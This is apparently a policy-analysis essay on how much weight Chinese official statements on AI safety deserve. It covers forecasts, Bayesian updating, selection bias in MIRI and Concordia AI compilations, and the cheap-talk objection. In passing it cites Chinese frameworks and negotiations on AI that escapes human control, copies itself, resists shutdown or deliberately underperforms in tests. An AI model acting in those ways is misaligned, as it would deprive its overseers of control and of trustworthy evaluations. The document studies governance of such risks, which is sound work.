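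Three reports of Wang's remarks again differ in emphasis. Caixin led with the missing law. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* led with his promise of early warning about jobs lost to AI. *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, described the planned standards as one of the fullest attempts anywhere to prevent loss of control. That description is the reporter's, and the report doesn't attribute the term "loss of control" to Wang. It does say he demanded that developers disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities, which would be a real burden on companies if it became law. He also offered them transition periods and room for experiments, and said that China would keep encouraging open AI development.

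The NDRC usually argues for growth, so a law it promotes may do as much to supply companies with data and computing power as to restrain them.

China moved faster abroad. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, less than four months later, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

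Talks with the United States also became more specific. In May, Sheehan had very low expectations of a grand bargain that included a hotline. In September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. UDN's *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026) cites an account run by Chinese state television, which said that in the next round China wanted to agree on which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, and on what each side must report, and how quickly, if a model escapes. These are practical questions, and officials would have little reason to raise them if "loss of control" were only rhetoric. The account relied on an unnamed person connected with the Chinese negotiators, so the negotiators may have been testing ideas without committing to them.

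Xi repeated the human-control phrase to Donald Trump on 19 November. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, he asked for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation.

Content security remained a concern. A week later the National Data Administration published draft rules on data for AI companies. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that the rules would forbid output that endangers national security or conflicts with "mainstream values", and would require companies to have an emergency response mechanism. The mechanism is in the draft's section on controlling AI output. An official could report it as progress on Xi's call for emergency response.

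### Scoring the forecasts

**Singer forecast "imminent regulatory action".** The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law six months after the study session, and the rules on human-like AI followed within a year. He was right that more regulation was coming, if "imminent" can mean within a year. He was less accurate about its target. He connected Xi's words with substantial risks from powerful models, but by November 2026 the binding rules on companies dealt mainly with content, labels and harm to users, and the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI imposed no specific duty. The October export controls come closest to his forecast, but they came eighteen months after the session and may have had another purpose.

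**Concordia AI forecast that the provision "will certainly be implemented".** This has partly come true. Officials have produced frameworks, standards and an article in a statute, and they say a comprehensive law is coming. They have until 2029 to finish. But the forecast is hard to prove wrong, because Concordia AI did not say what would count as implementation, and much of this work had begun before the plenum. Concordia AI left open whether China would pass a national AI law and whether a new agency would take charge of AI safety, and neither has happened so far.

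Wagner and Zhou's doubt that the speech would speed up implementation has held up best. TC260 went from its first framework to a draft list of standards in only four months, before the April session, and none of its later work was obviously faster. The promise to accelerate the AI law came more than a year after the speech, when Chinese models had improved and the dangers were more visible everywhere. The evidence supports their doubt but doesn't prove it, because nobody can know how slowly officials would have worked without the speech.

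China has formally met Sheehan's indicator of a new or strengthened safety institution, but the evidence is weak. The association launched in Paris is new, and Zhou Bowen's working group gives people who worry about frontier risk a role in writing standards, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model. The Cyberspace Administration can, and it would be a more convincing sign if it added tests for weapons knowledge and evasion of human control to its registration process.

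## How much one line should change an analyst's estimate

An analyst who finds a new line on AI safety/security in a Party document should usually change her estimate a little. How much depends on the features of the line and on what she is estimating. The table compares the July 2024 clause with five other lines that Western analysts quote. Its last row lists later measures on related subjects, which the lines may or may not have caused.

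| | October 2018 study session | April 2023 Politburo meeting | October 2023 initiative | July 2024 Decision | April 2025 study session | July 2026 speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "anquan, reliable and controllable" | attach importance to preventing risks | AI always under human control | establish an AI safety/security regulatory system | "unprecedented risks"; early warning | "loss of control" |
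| Authority | Xi, in a readout | Politburo, in a readout | Xi, to foreign governments | Central Committee | Xi, in a readout | Xi, in a public speech |
| Novelty | "controllable" came from computer security | stock phrase | same wording as experts' norms of 2021 | new call for regulation at this level | stronger adjective, more detailed measures | his first known use of the term for AI |
| Specificity | no particular danger | no particular danger | human control, but not how it might fail | no particular danger | measures, but no particular danger | a particular danger |
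| Position | end of the last paragraph | end of a paragraph on industry | one of eleven points | among hazards to the public | own paragraph, the shortest of five | second of four observations |
| Official commentary | 2024 study guide reuses it | *Economic Daily* on the AI term, not the risk | little beyond the 2021 norms | study guide on jobs, ethics and privacy | Gao Wen's essay on "historic opportunity" | Xinhua and *People's Daily* articles |
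| Repetition | frequent | routine in economic texts | Xi again in 2026 | partly gave way to "AI governance" | absent in October 2025, back in 2026 | a few months so far |
| What followed | rules on content | rules on content | a voluntary framework | draft standards; an article of law without duties | rules on AI companions | a promised AI law; export controls; talks with Washington |

Giving each line a point per row and adding them up would be a mistake because the features are connected. Officials repeat a phrase largely because somebody powerful used it, so separate points for high authority and frequent repetition would often count the same fact twice.

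The exact words are the best guide to which risk the leaders meant. "Controllable" can refer to censorship or imported chips, but 失控, "loss of control", is hard to read that way. Official commentary is the next best guide, because its writers have space to name a danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* gives an example. TC260's 2025 framework added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to its earlier scenario of AI competing with humans for control. An expert wrote on the internet regulator's website that the framework's principle of preventing loss of control guards against threats to human survival, and referred to "AI breaking loose".

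People writing for the Chinese state name loss of control when they want readers to think about it. The study guide to the 2024 Decision named jobs, ethics and privacy instead, which makes it less likely that loss of control was the drafters' main concern. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary officials read the guide, while specialists read the framework.

Authority matters more when the question is whether the leadership as a whole has accepted something. The 2024 clause is the only one of the six that the Central Committee adopted. But authority and precision don't always go together. In September 2026 TC260 published a third version of its framework. MIRI quotes it on "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that makes itself better, and on how this might outrun human control. The framework also covers reports of models that resist being shut down or deliberately do badly in tests.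 No plenum text is this detailed, though the Politburo may never have discussed any of these points.

In estimating how leaders rank a risk, what followed a line deserves the most weight, since binding rules cost companies money and take officials effort. Novelty is useful only after a check against older texts, which made "unprecedented" less significant in 2025. Position was very informative in 2024, because the drafters had put content in a separate section, but much less so in the other cases. Repetition by lower officials deserves the least weight, because they have to repeat the words.

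### Bayes' rule, with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Its odds form is the easiest to use here:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The prior odds are the analyst's odds before she reads the line, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the line if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, and a ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged.

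The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst gives a 25% chance to the hypothesis that Chinese leaders treat loss of control of AI as a priority. She then reads the 2024 clause, and thinks leaders with this priority would have had a 60% chance of adopting it and leaders without it a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so her odds double from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a probability of 40%. She now takes the hypothesis more seriously but still thinks it is probably wrong.

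Now suppose she starts at 25% again with a different hypothesis, that the leaders want oversight of large-scale public harm from AI. She still thinks the twelve-character clause had a 60% chance of appearing if this is true, but only a 10% chance if it is false. The ratio is 6, so her odds become 6 to 3 and the probability rises to 67%.

The ratios differ because the clause is fairly probable even if the first hypothesis is false, but less so if the second is. Leaders who have never thought about AI escaping human control might still list it with disasters, unsafe food and epidemics because they fear accidents or sabotage. They would be less likely to list it there if they did not want any oversight of harm to the public.

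Both hypotheses start at 25% only to make them easier to compare. Leaders who treat loss of control as a priority presumably also want oversight of large-scale harm, so an analyst who considered both hypotheses together would have to start the broader one at least as high as the narrower one.

Two careful readers who agree on the likelihood ratio can still disagree about whether the Party is concerned about AI risk, because they started with different estimates. With a ratio of 2, a sceptic who starts at 5% ends at about 10%, and an optimist who starts at 60% ends at 75%. Some of the disagreement among DigiChina's contributors over the April 2025 readout may have come from different starting estimates, and rereading the text would not have resolved that part.

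Nobody has measured these ratios. A researcher would need many Party lines whose motives later became known. The security formula and the property tax are only two cases, and analysts remember them for their unusual histories. The arithmetic is still useful because it makes the analyst ask how probable the line would have been if her hypothesis were wrong, while people who quote a striking line often ask only whether it fits their hypothesis.

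### Counting one piece of evidence five times

Suppose the analyst finds five lines, each with a ratio of 2 for the hypothesis about loss of control. If she treats them as independent, she multiplies the five ratios to get 32, and her odds rise from 1:3 to 32:3, a probability of about 91%. But if four of the lines repeat the first, they were bound to appear once the first had, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Each of the four then has a ratio of 1, and her estimate stays at the 40% she reached after the first line.

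Real cases usually fall in between. The demand for human control appeared in the experts' norms of 2021, in Xi's initiative of 2023, and in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that he repeated it on his visit to Washington that September, and he repeated it to Trump in November. All five lines use the same phrase. Xi's adoption of the experts' words in 2023 added some evidence, because he could have left them out. The two statements to Trump added very little, since by then this was China's standard position. If each of the four later lines had a ratio of 1.2 given the lines before it, the probability would end at about 58%.

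The ratio can also fall below 1. A line that is half as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false has a ratio of one half, and it cancels a line with a ratio of 2. A collector might find five independent lines of each kind but publish only the ones that support the hypothesis. A reader who started at 25% and took those five as the full record would move to 91%, though all ten lines together would leave the estimate at 25%.

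### What the compilations select

The stated purpose of MIRI's *Promising Signals* memos is to compile statements by the Chinese government and prominent people that show a desire to coordinate on AI. MIRI listed eleven items in April 2026, twelve in July and thirteen in October. None of the three editions includes a statement that suggests the opposite.

The April edition mentioned the Third Plenum only through The Economist and did not quote the clause. It repeated the magazine's view that the call to monitor AI safety referred to AI's "potential to endanger humans", an interpretation of anquan that the Decision does not state. In July MIRI dropped this item, the only one about a document the Party wrote for its own officials. None of the editions mentions the April 2025 study session, though it would have helped MIRI's case.

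Four of the July edition's twelve items quote Xi, Premier Li Qiang or Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, and three more are diplomatic texts or speeches. The other five concern scholars or the safety association to which some of them belong. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of those five. He has warned the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and has signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. His views are clear, but four items about him are not four independent pieces of evidence about what the Politburo thinks.

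Scholars' statements are also hard to interpret as evidence of the leadership's views. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that sensible people in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may sometimes be a mouthpiece. Yi Zeng's warnings are therefore good evidence that the Party tolerates talk of extinction. They could also mean that officials find it useful for a respected scientist to give such warnings abroad, or that he is worried himself.

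The October update was careful but selective. MIRI corrected the founding date of the safety association, added TC260's September passage on self-improving AI, and removed its own remark that Xi had warned AI "could escape human control", leaving only his words. But it left out other Chinese statements from September. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a version of The Straits Times' article, reports the reaction after Elon Musk and the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development at the frontier. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering". *China Daily* called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the *Global Times* called Anthropic's part in them a "Cold War playbook".

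These lines are evidence against China wanting to slow AI together with American companies. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that China has noticed the danger, since the *Global Times* argued that excluding China would raise the risk of loss of control. A compiler should still have included them, because MIRI's subject is the desire to coordinate.

Even a single speech can contain some lines that suggest concern about AI risk and others that suggest less of it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that Xi also reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in the Shanghai speech, despite the safety concerns. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. MIRI quotes the sentence on loss of control but not the commitment to open source. Similarly, a reader who took only the risk paragraph from the April 2025 readout would miss what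 Trivium China considered its main message, that developing AI is a top priority.

MIRI concludes that China has "consistently signaled", since 2017 or earlier, that it is willing to take part in governing AI globally. The list of favourable lines is adequate evidence of willingness, but it cannot show that the signals were consistent, because that depends on the whole record.

Concordia AI's reviews cover laws, diplomacy, research, expert opinion and companies, and they explain much of their method. For its review of 2024, Concordia AI counted the forums at China's World AI Conference and found 15 of 107 on safety or governance, up from 10 of 133 the year before. At the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing, it found none among the seven AI forums in 2024 or the six in 2023. By this count, interest grew at one conference but not at the other. The count is broad, because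 a forum with "law" or "ethics" in its name also qualified.

The same review reports that Chinese institutions published about 18 papers a month on frontier safety in 2024, up from about seven in 2023, but suggests that interest may have levelled off. A footnote adds that TC260's February 2024 document mentioned long-term risks such as self-replication, and that the latest draft of the national standard based on it dropped them. Kwan Yee Ng mentioned the same omission from the first draft in her talk *AI Policy in China*. This is contrary evidence that readers will miss if they read only the review's summary.

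The section on expert views is more one-sided. Concordia AI states that, because of limited data and space, it covers experts who expressed concern about frontier risks, though it acknowledges that others disagree. The section can therefore show which risks concern these experts, but not how common such concern is among experts overall. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, does report unwelcome findings. It reported that a major state-affiliated think tank considered loss of control a medium-to-low priority, and issue #23 noted that the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirement.

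Concordia AI sometimes states conclusions more firmly than its evidence supports, as when it wrote that the plenum provision "will certainly be implemented". It also has a stake in the field. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Concordia AI worked with Shanghai AI Lab, one of the institutions whose work it reviews, on a framework for managing frontier risks.

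Several other sources rely on Concordia AI. CNA's article quotes Concordia's founder, Brian Tse. A column in Jewish World Review uses Concordia's 2026 report to support the claim that Chinese concern has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. MIRI cites Concordia's interview with Yi Zeng. An analyst who read all of these would have good reason to trust the facts, but she would be wrong to count Concordia and the other three as four independent judgements that China takes AI safety seriously.

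### The case for compiling

A one-sided list can still refute a sweeping claim. Xi's July 2026 sentence disproves the claim that no Chinese leader has ever mentioned loss of control, and contrary statements would not change that. MIRI's list is useful to an American official who has been told that Beijing refuses even to discuss the subject.

Access is also a problem, because most people who make AI policy in Washington or London can't read a Party document, and few would search through hundreds for the one that matters. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), an online post, reproduces the executive summary of Concordia AI's first report, which was meant to close a gap in foreigners' knowledge of Chinese thinking. Without a compiler like Concordia, many would depend on whichever quotation reached the newspapers.

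Compilations also show change over time. An analyst can compare Xi's wording in 2018 with his wording in 2026, and the seven papers a month in 2023 with the "nearly 15" that Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported for the months before May 2024. A collection with stated rules, like the count of conference forums, can help estimate a likelihood ratio because it also records the occasions when nobody raised the subject.

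### The cheap-talk objection

A sceptic can accept that every quotation is accurate but deny that any of them is evidence of concern, because the statements may be what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and don't commit the sender to anything. If Chinese leaders would make the same statements whether or not they feared AI, the likelihood ratio is 1 and an analyst can learn nothing about their fears from the statements. Sceptics offer two other motives for making them, political control at home and diplomacy abroad.

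Alex Colville makes the argument about control in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He was answering Westerners who saw Chinese and foreign views converging, including Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They had some reason to, since 17 Chinese companies had pledged in December 2024 to test their models for safety/security. Colville looked at the official standards for such tests. Those published in March 2025 require a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which developers must update every month, and list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, and the correct answers treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

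Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to these standards, so Colville thinks the standards show what the companies understood by "safety". He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and praised the government's efforts instead. The third named some but steered him towards official initiatives. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 report that also found that Chinese technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

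Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, extends the argument to the top of the security services. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security and the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader might cause unrest. Lee concludes that China's main debate is between control and speed, rather than between safety and speed as in the United States. When Xi calls for human control, she asks, "whose control?" On the side of speed, the government wants the use of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027.

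The diplomatic motive is easiest to see in Xi's 2026 speech. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026) grants that Xi "said all the right words" but finds them largely self-serving. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks China wants access to foreign models, chips and talent because it still needs them. Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) shows how the conference grew from a product of domestic technology policy into a platform for China's claim to lead on AI governance. We would expect a Chinese leader speaking there to sound responsible.

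The objection has force because China has done little where safety would be expensive. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reports that Chinese law does not require developers to test whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, though companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. It also noted that the association launched in Paris had no dedicated staff or budget. Many observers had hoped that the plenum clause would lead to a body that tests frontier models, but so far the result had been a platform for dialogue with foreigners.

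Colville has strong evidence about what Chinese companies must test for first, but it doesn't explain everything regulators write. Passages on AI that copies itself or resists being shut down do nothing for censorship, yet TC260 has now published three frameworks with such material. The chatbots' answers show that Chinese models are censored, which few people doubt, but they don't show whether anyone also fears losing control of them. Colville himself accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that dialogue on catastrophic risks is worthwhile.

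Lee's question also has an answer that supports the other side. An AI system that escapes its developers has also escaped the Party, so leaders who care above all about political control have their own reason to fear loss of control. Lee argues that the people most worried about this risk have much less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies, not that the risk is absent from Chinese policy. Chen's essay supports this claim about priority. Tse, quoted by CNA, concedes much of Lee's point by saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on how to frame and rank them.

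The diplomatic explanation works best for speeches to foreigners and badly for documents that foreigners were unlikely to read. Sheehan and Singer gave good reasons to think that TC260's second framework was written mainly for Chinese readers. Some later steps also have a practical purpose at home. NDTV's article mentions official guidelines on rogue AI agents and a draft cybercrime law that would make companies prevent their models from producing malicious code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed tester added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026. These steps are modest, and the draft law is more about criminals than AI escaping human control, but impressing foreign governments is an unlikely motive for them.

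Statements that don't bind the speaker can also carry information when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. The Politburo wants its officials to understand their instructions, so it has little reason to mislead them about what to work on. It has more reason to mislead a rival government, so an analyst should usually give more weight to a line in a Decision or a domestic study session than to equally specific words at a summit. This is hard to apply because the most specific words, Xi's on loss of control, came at an international conference, and the Decision's wording was vague.

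The timing of the statements does not settle the dispute, because both explanations predict more talk of safety as Chinese models improve. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong. Xiaomeng Lu, writing for DigiChina, argues that the dangers come closer and foreign customers want reassurance.

The explanations imply different next steps by regulators. If the motive is control, we should expect new rules to mostly concern content and ideology. Schaefer expected Xi's speech to lead to more pre-release testing of what models can do and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. The sceptics would struggle to explain a compulsory test of whether models can help with weapons or evade human control, because it would delay Chinese products without making them easier to censor.
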